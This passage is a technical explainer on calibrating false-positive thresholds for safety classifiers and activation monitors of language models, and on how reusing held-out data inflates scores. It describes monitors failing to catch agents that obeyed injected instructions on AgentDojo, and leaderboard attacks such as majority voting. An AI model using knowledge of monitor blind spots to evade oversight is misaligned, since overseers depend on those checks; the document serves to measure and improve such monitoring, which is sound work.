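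Recall on the 200 harmful prompts is still an unbiased estimate for the chosen threshold, since the developer set it using only the harmless prompts. But it is the recall at the true false positive rate, which the developer doesn't know. With the two normal curves from above, recall is about 73% at a true rate of 1%, 65% at 0.55% and 80% at 1.8%. A developer who compares checkpoints by their recall at a 1% limit will therefore tend to favour those whose thresholds are too low by chance. The selected checkpoint's extra recall may be partly real, but it comes with extra false positives that the reported 1% leaves out.

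Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, measured this spread for a detector that looks for a statistical watermark in AI-written text. They used 200 unmarked texts to set a threshold that would limit the false positive rate to 5%, tested it on 800 others, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The false positive rate on the 800 texts averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points.

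The Beta law, with an allowance for sampling error in the 800 test texts, predicts a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the small number of texts used to set the threshold can explain nearly all of the spread. Recall varied even more, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points around an average of 78%. Samaraweera and Shekhar recommend that developers publish this variation along with the detector's performance. Their test texts were separate from the texts that set the threshold, so using a fresh test set doesn't reduce the spread, though it does let the developer measure the resulting rate.

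This also makes the multi-turn probe's false positive rate of 8.6% less surprising. The earlier estimate, that chance would produce such a result one time in twelve, assumed a true rate of exactly 5%. But Subramanian and colleagues set the threshold on only part of their 364 development conversations, so the true rate could easily have been higher.

### Certifying the limit

A developer who needs to be confident of staying under the limit has to aim below it. For a limit α and an allowed failure probability δ, the developer uses the Beta law to find the lowest threshold for which the chance of a true rate above α is at most δ. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the classifier can flag only 4 prompts instead of 10. With a 5% limit, it can flag 38 instead of 50.

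Under the normal curves, moving from 10 flagged prompts to 4 lowers recall from about 74% to 64%. Whether the guarantee justifies that loss depends on what happens when the limit is broken. A team whose filter blocks paying customers may need the guarantee, while one that sends flagged prompts to a reviewer can probably adjust the threshold after a week of traffic.

With too little data, no threshold qualifies. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest harmless score, which flags none of the m prompts. The true rate exceeds α only if all m prompts fall outside the top α share, and the probability of this is (1 − α)^m. Keeping it at or below δ requires

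m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires 59 harmless cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this rule to decide whether a safety monitor can have a threshold at all, and credits earlier work by Tong, Feng and Li on classifiers with a guaranteed error rate. The 59 cases don't measure recall, which may be very low at such a strict threshold.

The certificate depends on several conditions:

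- The developer must fix the classifier before using these cases. Harmless prompts that helped to train it or to choose the checkpoint don't count.
- The cases must be independent. Sixty prompts written from five templates carry much less information than sixty unrelated ones.
- The classifier must flag only scores strictly above the threshold. Ties then make the true rate lower than the Beta law predicts, which is safe. If the classifier also flags scores equal to the threshold, ties can push the rate over the limit. Gao's code originally did this, although correcting it changed none of the decisions.
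- The guarantee covers one classifier. A developer who wants to certify 20 checkpoints and then choose freely among them can divide δ by 20, which raises the minimum for a 5% limit from 59 cases to 117.

### Looser and more general guarantees

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give a different bound for a detector that learns only from safe data. If the threshold flags a share q of m separate safe cases, then with probability 1 − δ the true false positive rate is at most

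q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

The bound comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the largest gap between the observed and the true distribution of scores. With 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts flagged and 95% confidence, it gives an upper limit of 5.3%. The Beta law gives 1.7%. The difference grows as the limit gets stricter, as the number of harmless cases needed to certify any threshold at all shows:

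| False positive limit | Cases needed, Beta law | Cases needed, DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 185 |
| 5% | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

DKW is so loose here because it allows the same error at every threshold, even though the observed share of prompts above a very high threshold varies much less than the share above a moderate one. But it holds for all thresholds at once, so a developer can look at the scores, pick a threshold for any reason, including the highest F1, and still quote the bound. The Beta certificate covers only a threshold at a rank that the developer fixed without looking at the scores.

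Chen and colleagues present the bound as a procedure for deployment. In their own experiments, they read recall at a 5% false positive rate directly from the test results, without using a separate set to choose thresholds.

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can handle several requirements together. The developer lists some thresholds in advance and tests each one against the hypothesis that it breaks a requirement. After correcting for the number of tests, the developer may choose any threshold that passes, for example the one with the highest recall. If none passes, the method returns no threshold. When the only requirement is a false positive limit, the developer can test the thresholds in order from the strictest to the loosest and stop at the first failure. The result is the same as with the Beta certificate, as long as the list of thresholds is fine enough.

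In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Learn-then-Test to a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail. They required a maximum false positive rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time, with 90% confidence in both. The method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the requirements. In the remaining runs, both requirements held on new attempts at familiar tasks.

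A simpler method, which sets the threshold from the peak scores of successful attempts, always returned a threshold but met the false positive limit in only 57% to 71% of runs. This is unsurprising, because methods of this type meet the limit only on average over many calibration sets. By the Beta law, they should meet it in a little over half of individual cases. The comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test, because its success rate excludes the runs in which it returned no threshold.

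On unfamiliar tasks, the false positive limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs that Learn-then-Test had certified, and in at most 21% of runs with the simpler method. No certificate covers these tasks, because they don't come from the same source as the calibration data.

### When a carefully set threshold still fails

A threshold can fail for reasons other than selection bias. Gao used four benchmarks to audit monitors that read a language model's internal activations. Gao set every threshold with the Beta certificate on separate calibration data, so selection bias caused none of the failures in the audit.

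One of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Gao ran each task ten times and counted the task as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless attempts. This is stricter than counting each attempt separately. If each harmless attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten harmless attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one. The rate per task is probably more useful for a user who retries a task until it works.

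With 100 harmless cases for calibration, the certificate allowed a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 harmless test cases (18.7%), and a version that also used the visible text flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same source, the chance of 14 or more flags would be 0.17%, even after accounting for random variation in the threshold. The two sets of tasks therefore almost certainly differ, which is distribution shift. If the threshold had been set on the 75 test cases instead, the false-positive rate would have been below 10% by construction, and nobody would have noticed the shift.

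Chen and colleagues found much larger shifts. They set a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts from familiar sources, then applied it to harmless text from two new sources. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of that text, depending on the language model. After they recalibrated it with a small labelled sample that included 1% of the new harmless text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 4.1%.

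Gao's audit also tested a monitor that averages activations over the whole request. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.922. At the threshold for the 5% limit, it raised no false alarms but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. At the 10% limit, it caught four.

These results are compatible because AUROC measures the ranking of all pairs. If the top 5% of harmless cases outscored every harmful one, AUROC could still be as high as 0.95, yet any threshold that met the 5% limit would catch no harmful cases. Part of the gap also arises because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over whole tasks. The sample of 38 cases is small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but a true recall much above 9% would still be hard to reconcile with no detections. The problem is that the monitor separates harmful from harmless cases poorly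 at the top of its range, and neither more calibration data nor a fresh test set would fix that.

This is a reason to choose checkpoints by the metric that matters in use. On a benchmark where the monitor predicts refusals, Gao trained a version to perform well at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version, and so labels the improvement exploratory.

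On the fourth benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, an agent carries out tasks in business software. The activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 harmless cases for calibration, and even a 10% limit on the false positive rate requires 29. The certificate therefore gave no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports the resulting 0% false positive rate as an abstention rather than a success.

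## Repeated feedback: when each new version is shaped by earlier scores

The calculations so far assume that the developer chooses all the candidates before scoring any. Real teams usually design each version using earlier scores on the same held-out set. The resulting adaptive overfitting can make scores much less accurate than choosing from a fixed list can.

### Why the fixed-list calculation fails

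Suppose a developer fixes a list of k candidates and scores them on n held-out items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that any one score is off by more than ε to 2 exp(−2ε²n). Adding up these chances over the whole list gives

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With probability 1 − δ, every score is therefore within √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of the true value. For the 200 harmful prompts in the running example, at 95% confidence, this bound is 13 points for 20 candidates and 17 points for 2,000. Both figures are far above the earlier average bias of 4 points because the bound has to hold in unlucky cases and for any true recall. But the bound grows very slowly with the number of candidates, in proportion to √(log k / n).

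Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once a candidate depends on earlier scores. If the developer designs version 21 after seeing the recall of the first 20, different scores would have led to a different version 21. A safe calculation therefore has to count every version the developer might have built, not just the one they did build. Recall on 200 prompts can take 201 values, so there are 201^20, or about 10^46, possible sequences of 20 scores. With that many candidates, the formula gives an error of 52 points. For k earlier scores and n prompts, the error is of order √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

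Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces errors of order √(k/n), so this estimate isn't just the result of crude counting.

### The majority-vote attack

The attacker doesn't read the prompts or build a classifier. All the attack requires is a way to submit a list of labels and see its exact accuracy:

1. Label every held-out prompt by tossing a coin, and submit the list. Do this k times.
2. If a list scores below 50%, swap all its labels, so that it scores above 50%.
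3. Label each prompt by majority vote of the k lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below 50%. Zheng (*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, 2015) instead swaps the labels in those lists to use every query.

The attacker can still only guess at random on new prompts, so the true accuracy is 50%. On n held-out prompts, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the swap, it scores above 50% by an average of 0.4/√n. With 1,200 prompts that is 1.15 percentage points, so each list has a 51.15% chance of being right about any given held-out prompt.

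The vote adds up these tiny advantages. Out of 100 lists, an average of 51.15 are right about a given prompt, with a standard deviation of 5. The average is 0.23 standard deviations above the 50 votes needed, so the majority is right with probability Φ(0.23), or 59%. In general,

held-out accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n),

where the last step requires k to be much smaller than n. The table compares the attack with simply keeping the best of the k random lists, which is the fixed-list case.

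| Queries on 1,200 prompts | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.2% | 52.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 53.6% | 59.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 54.7% | 76.7% | 50% |

Zheng simulated the attack on 1,000 labels and reached about 80% accuracy after 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% given by the formula. The same number of submissions inflates the score more on a smaller set. If the attacker sees only recall on the 200 harmful prompts, 100 queries raise the measured recall of a coin-tossing filter from 50% to 71%, while its false positive rate stays at 50%.

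The number of possible labels also affects how much repeated feedback can inflate a score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) reports that the gain from an attack that guesses each label separately is roughly inversely proportional to the number of classes. A filter that only decides whether to flag is the most exposed because it has just two classes.

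Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, measure the gap by how many questions a dataset of n items can support. That number grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but only in proportion to n if the analyst chooses questions after seeing exact answers to earlier ones. A single round of adaptation is enough to cause the damage, as in the attack above, where only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

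Ordinary developers train classifiers on real examples rather than building them from coin tosses. The attack matters because it shows that no guarantee covering every possible developer can be better than √(k/n) if the developer sees exact scores.

### A similar mistake without an attacker

An honest developer can still make a milder version of the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2015 paper with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random numerical attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

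The simulated analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label. As a precaution, the analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation has the same sign in the training and held-out data and is at least one standard error in size in both. About 500 attributes pass by chance. The analyst combines them in a simple vote, and the resulting classifier scores 63% on both sets.

The arithmetic is the same as in the attack. The surviving attributes have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label on the held-out data. Together, 500 of them shift the vote by 0.34 standard deviations, which gives a held-out accuracy of Φ(0.34), or 63%. A safety team would repeat the mistake if it tested hundreds of keywords or rules on its held-out prompts, kept those that seemed to help, and then scored the combined filter on the same prompts.

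In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) give a similar example, in which a scientist combines many weak findings into a single strong but false one. They see it as a model of what an "honest, yet not careful enough scientist" might do.

### Limiting what the developer learns

The standard defences restrict feedback, and there are two main ways to prove that a restriction works. The first is description length, which extends the count of score sequences above. If the developer can receive only N different sequences of answers, the fixed-list formula holds with N in place of k. Twenty exact recall scores allow 10^46 sequences, but twenty yes-or-no answers allow only about a million. The second is differential privacy, which was developed for research on confidential data and relies on noise. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in its data changes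 the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Anything the developer builds from private answers is also private, including the next classifier. Dwork and colleagues proved in their 2014 paper that such a classifier will, with high probability, score about the same on the held-out data as on new data. Intuitively, a developer can't fit a classifier to the quirks of particular items if no single item has much influence on the answers.

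With suitable noise, the number of held-out items needed for k adaptive queries grows roughly as √k instead of k. This greatly reduces the number of items needed when k is large, but the constants matter a lot for small datasets.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in the 2015 paper, gives the developer free use of the training data but controls all access to the held-out data. Someone first sets an allowed gap T between training and held-out scores, a noise level and a budget B. For each candidate, the algorithm then works as follows:

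1. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds random noise to T and compares the gap between the two scores with the result.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score plus fresh noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A developer whose candidates don't overfit learns only that the two scores roughly agree, which reveals almost nothing else about the held-out data. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than n².

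Dwork and colleagues ran their simulated analyst again with Thresholdout, setting T to 0.04 and the noise level to 0.01. The analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. They also tried data in which 20 attributes did carry information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise.

Thresholdout is awkward for fine-tuned language models, which often score close to 100% on their training data. If a checkpoint has 99% recall on the training data and 90% on the held-out data, the nine-point gap uses up one unit of the budget, and nearly every later checkpoint will use up another. Dwork and colleagues note that the score compared with the held-out score doesn't have to come from the training set. A developer could use a second validation set instead, but would have to find or set aside more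 labelled data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for machine learning competition leaderboards. It has one setting, a step size η. When a developer submits a new candidate, the algorithm compares the candidate's score with the best score published so far. If the new score is higher by more than η, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score, and the developer learns only that the candidate did not beat that score by more than η.

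The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of η the published best can rise only about 1/η times. The times and new values of those rises determine the whole history, so there are far fewer possible histories than if exact scores were published. With the best choice of step, the published score stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true performance of the best candidate so far. The number of candidates, k, appears only inside the logarithm. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can achieve an error of smaller order than √(log k / n), even when the list of candidates is fixed in advance.

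A version for practical use sets the step automatically, publishing a new score if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version showed only a small bias, while exact scores were badly inflated.

They describe the rule as a heuristic, and Zheng found a way around it. If a new submission corrects one label, its lead is 1/n and the required step is also 1/n, so the algorithm doesn't publish a new score. If it corrects two labels, the lead is 2/n but the required step is only √2/n, so the algorithm publishes the new score. An attacker can therefore change labels in pairs and keep the changes that improve the published score. Zheng also shows that the guarantee weakens if one person has several accounts, because each account has its own best score. The same would apply in a company where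 several engineers each track their own best version on the same data.

The Ladder can also fail on small samples. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked it with a method close to forward selection, an ordinary way of building a regression model. The attacker submits one model for each available feature and keeps the feature whose model was the last to raise the published score. The attacker then tries adding each of the other features to it, and repeats.

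Chaibub Neto and colleagues first simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features each. They divided the cases equally into training, leaderboard and final test sets, and shuffled the outcomes so that no feature had predictive value. A model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1.0 on their scale. After ten rounds, the attacker's model had a leaderboard error of about 0.4, although its expected error on new data was still close to 1. Ten rounds take nearly 10,000 submissions, and the researchers assume that the organisers set no limit on submissions.

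They repeated the attack on brain-scan data from 628 people, with about 210 in the leaderboard set, roughly the number of harmful prompts in the running example. The overfitting again grew with each round, but it was much smaller when the Ladder required stronger evidence of improvement. They propose publishing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead of the exact best score, which makes it harder to tell which feature produced a small gain.

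### Yes-or-no answers

Nakkiran and Błasiok go further and remove the scores. In their Generic Holdout, the developer explores one part of the data freely and uses the other part to test a specific claim, such as "this version has a recall above 85%". The developer learns only whether the claim passed a statistical test, not by how much it passed or failed.

Suppose that each test has a probability of at most p of passing a false claim, and that the developer tests up to s claims but stops once m of them have passed. The probability of ever passing a false claim is then at most

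s^m × p.

If the developer stops at the first pass, this is s × p, exactly the correction for a fixed list. Adaptation requires no larger correction because every answer before the first "yes" is "no", so the developer could in principle have written the whole list in advance by assuming that each version would fail. Testing the versions one at a time only saves the work of building those that turn out not to be needed.

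The method doesn't produce a performance figure. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another holdout to measure how strong the evidence is for claims that have passed.

Other systems use yes-or-no answers to compare each version with the current best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a one-bit Ladder, which reveals only whether a new model beat the best so far. REUSE, described in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also requires the new version to win by a statistically convincing margin. It uses only the items on which the two versions disagree and calculates how likely the new one would be to win so many of them by luck. REUSE requires stronger evidence with each round and each accepted change, because the number of possible histories grows.

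Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an ordinary classification task, where a language model proposed changes over 200 rounds. With 2,000 held-out examples, a system that accepted any apparent gain made 13.0 changes per run, nearly a fifth of which were false, meaning they brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted 3.2 changes per run, none of them false, and its final classifiers were almost as good as that system's. A simpler correction, which ignores adaptation and divides the error allowance equally among all comparisons, also accepted no false changes, but it improved the classifier by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE. The advantage of REUSE over this correction was therefore faster progress, probably because its threshold for accepting a change is lower in early rounds, when large gains are easiest to find.

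### Do the defences work with 200 harmful prompts?

In the running example, the team wants to detect differences of one or two percentage points in recall. Most of the defences are far too coarse for that.

Thresholdout's theorem would require about 4.5 million harmful prompts to keep 20 answers within five points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose much smaller ones for their experiment. But sampling error is seven times larger with 200 examples than with the 10,000 in their experiment. Scaling their settings for 200 examples gives an allowed gap of 28 points and a noise level of 7 points.

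The Ladder has the same problem. Zheng's rule of thumb is that a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 examples and a precision of 0.01 about a million, which implies steps of 17 points for 200 examples. Even with the best possible step, Blum and Hardt's bound guarantees only that the published score is within 53 points of the true value after 20 versions, which is no better than the 52 points that simple counting gave for exact scores.

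The version that sets its own step is more usable. Two checkpoints that disagree on 7 of the 200 harmful prompts would need to differ by more than 1.3 points, so the new one would have to be right on at least five of those seven. An equally good checkpoint would do that 23% of the time, so the rule filters out some of the noise but offers no guarantee.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared noise-based methods with the simplest alternative, splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each query. They improved the existing bounds for noise-based methods considerably, but still found that splitting gives tighter bounds unless both the dataset and the number of queries are large. For 20 queries on 200 examples, their bound for adding normally distributed noise is about 89 percentage points either side. Splitting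 leaves only ten examples per query but narrows the margin to 58 points, which is still too wide to be useful.

Rogers and colleagues therefore propose Guess and Check. The developer uses one part of the data to guess a score and a margin of error, and the algorithm checks the guess against the rest. Confirming a correct guess reveals little about the rest of the data, so the margins stay much narrower than the worst-case bounds as long as most guesses are correct. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat splitting even at modest sample sizes.

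Yes-or-no comparisons between versions also need more data. Bertran and colleagues calculate margins of 2.4 to 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples, 50 versions and up to seven improvements. With 200 examples, the margins are five times as wide, or 12 to 24 points. A tighter calculation narrows the margins when recall is high, but a measured recall of 90% at the seventh improvement would still support claiming a recall of only about 71%.

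In the first round under REUSE at 95% confidence, a new checkpoint could replace one that misses 20 prompts only if it caught at least eight of them, even if it kept every earlier catch. By round 20, after three accepted changes, a new checkpoint would need to catch 29 prompts that the current one misses, again without losing any. If the current checkpoint misses only 20, even a perfect filter would fail the test.

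The picture improves quickly with more data. Sun and colleagues give the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect as

√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n),

where d is the share of items on which the two versions disagree and δ is the error allowance for that comparison. For checkpoints that disagree on 3.6% of harmful prompts, detecting a gain of two points takes about 900 harmful prompts in the first round, and about 3,500 in round 20 after three accepted changes. Many companies could collect that many.

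The Generic Holdout works with 200 harmful prompts if the team asks whether a version meets a minimum standard, not whether it beats another version. To show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 85%, a single version fixed in advance has to catch 179 of the 200. If the team may try up to 20 versions, each designed after the previous one failed, the requirement rises to 184, and for 100 versions it rises to 186. Allowing for adaptation raises the requirement only slightly, but the test is hard to pass. A filter with a true recall of 90% would catch 184 or more only about one time in five, whereas one with a recall of 95% would nearly always pass.

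These guarantees all assume that the developer never sees the held-out prompts. If an engineer reads the 20 missed prompts and writes training examples to fix them, the next version is trained using far more information about the held-out set than any score would provide. That version may well be better, but its recall on those 200 prompts is no longer good evidence of improvement.

### Developers who react only to clear gains

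A team without thousands of harmful prompts may still overfit less than the worst-case theory implies. Blum and Hardt observe that a developer who uses held-out data only to check whether the latest version scores well above the previous best is effectively running the Ladder by hand. Small changes in score don't influence the next design, so little information about the held-out data reaches it. Later sections examine how much people and AI agents overfit in practice.

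Allouah and Duchi's *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection can weaken when developers care about several measures. With one overall score, the developer learns something only when a version sets a new record. But a safety filter may have separate scores for jailbreaks, self-harm, several languages and false alarms. A version that is mediocre overall can still set a record on one of these scores, or on some weighted average of them, and each such record gives the developer information to use in the next version.

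If users may weight the measures in any way they like, the amount of test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of measures until it levels off at about √k, the amount needed to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries. It reaches that level with only about log k measures. If users may compare versions on only one measure at a time, reaching that level takes on the order of k measures.

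Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted random rules for sending questions to one of two models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote in a final submission. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final submission came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. That share rose to 95% when the attacker instead saw each submission's task-by-task scores, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task.

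These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, a safety team that studies scores for 15 categories after every run can't assume it is as well protected as a team that looks only for clear gains in a single score.

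## What competitions and rebuilt test sets show

The worst-case results in adaptive data analysis come from attackers who build classifiers from random guesses. Competitions whose organisers hold back a second test set show how much ordinary developers overfit, as do new test sets that researchers have collected for old benchmarks. Both suggest that the bias is usually small. But most of this evidence concerns accuracy on thousands of examples, whereas a safety team often wants to estimate a miss rate from a few hundred harmful prompts.

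### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions in which entrants receive the test examples without labels and submit predictions for all of them. It normally divides the test set at random into a public part and a private part. During the contest, a leaderboard shows each submission's score on the public part, which entrants can use to improve their next submission. The private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. The public part therefore works like a heavily reused validation set, and the private part like a fresh test set from the same source.

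*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Its closest analysis, at three levels of detail, covered the 34 contests scored by accuracy.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" first plots private against public accuracy for every submission in 34 Kaggle contests. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled. In all but one contest, the submissions lay close to the line where the two scores are equal.

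They then looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. Of the four contests with the most submissions, two showed little sign of a gap between public and private accuracy, and two showed gaps of about one percentage point. In one of those, a speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher, which overfitting can't explain. In the other, the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, the public scores were higher. That contest had almost 200,000 test examples, so a one-point gap is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. Adaptive overfitting is a plausible cause, given the contest's 24,532 submissions.

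Finally, they calculated how often a random division of the same test set would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the four contests. They were most common in the top 10% by public score and least common among each team's first submission, which teams made with the least feedback. Overfitting would produce this pattern. But picking the top 10% by public score creates some selection bias even if no team adapts to feedback, and with test sets this large even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

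Averaged over all submissions, public and private accuracy differed by no more than about two points in 29 of the 34 contests, and the difference was negative roughly as often as positive. This average is a weak test for selection bias, because it includes thousands of submissions that nobody would choose. The analysis of the top 10% is closer to the situation of a developer who publishes the best score.

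Roelofs and colleagues found likely causes for the larger differences in the other five contests. Three had only 300 to 500 test examples in total. One used brain recordings from seven people and divided them by person. In the fifth, the organisers cut long sensor recordings into pieces and divided them in a way that wasn't truly random. The researchers don't attribute any of these differences to adaptive overfitting, partly because the differences shrank among the very best submissions.

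The remaining 86 contests used other measures (AUROC in 40 of them), and their results looked similar, although error bars couldn't be computed from the public records. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary work, and tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples for a test set that many people will reuse.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, much longer than a typical contest lasts. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 small test images in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most papers report results on its 50,000 validation images.

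Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They took the images from the same collection of 80 million as the original, matched how often each search keyword appeared, and repeated the original labelling procedure. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they tested more models on CIFAR-10 and built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images.

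Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The rankings hardly changed. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with error rates calculated from the published accuracies:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original error | New error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 times |
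| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 times |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 times |

Recht and colleagues split the fall in a model's score into three parts:

- how far the original score exceeds the model's true accuracy on the original source, which includes any adaptive overfitting
- how far true accuracy on the original source exceeds true accuracy on the new source, which is distribution shift
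- sampling error in the new score.

Sampling error is too small to explain the falls in accuracy, since a 95% confidence interval on either new test set extends only about one point either side. To separate the other two possible causes, adaptation to the original test images and distribution shift, the researchers compared models of different ages. Newer models have had more chances to adapt, so if adaptation were the main cause, gains on the original test set would bring smaller and smaller gains on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the original test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The researchers therefore attribute the falls to distribution shift.

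The best model in the table lost the fewest points but had the largest relative increase in errors, so a slope above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that better models cope better with new images. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(a) falls by the same amount for every classifier, where a is the classifier's accuracy and Φ⁻¹(a) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share a of the area to its left. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary, the fall is between 0.42 and 0.48 and does not grow with accuracy, which is what a harder test set would produce without any overfitting.

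On ImageNet, the distance is between 0.31 and 0.36, and the two weakest models have the smallest values. This is consistent with about a point of overfitting in the newer models, but a wider spread of difficulty in the new images could also explain it.

Recht and colleagues also tested how much the choice of images matters. They asked online workers which candidate images belonged to a given class, as the creators of ImageNet had done, and built three test sets from the answers:

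| New ImageNet set | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Images that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same pool of photographs and passed a manual check for wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. Small choices in data collection can therefore cause falls as large as the one observed. The comparison doesn't show which choice caused that fall, because the largest fall came in the set that best matched the original, whose images had an average share of 71%. Recht and colleagues call distribution shift their leading hypothesis. They also can't rule out that reuse of the old test sets inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the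 rankings unchanged.

### Tuning every model on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models in a controlled experiment to measure such a uniform inflation directly. They point out that tuning on the test set is common. For example, the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, checks the model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint, even though most papers use those same images as the test set.

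They used two image benchmarks and three language tasks from a collection called GLUE: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each benchmark, they took eight model designs and repeated the following steps 30 times per design:

1. Divide the data afresh into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and random seed, and train a model with each.
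3. Pick the model with the best validation score, and separately the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two.

The validation and test sets are interchangeable, so the two models should on average perform equally well on new data. If the sets are the same size, the average gap in step 4 therefore estimates the selection bias.

| Benchmark | Average gap, range over eight designs | Designs that changed rank when all tuned on test data |
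|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0 |
| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 2 |
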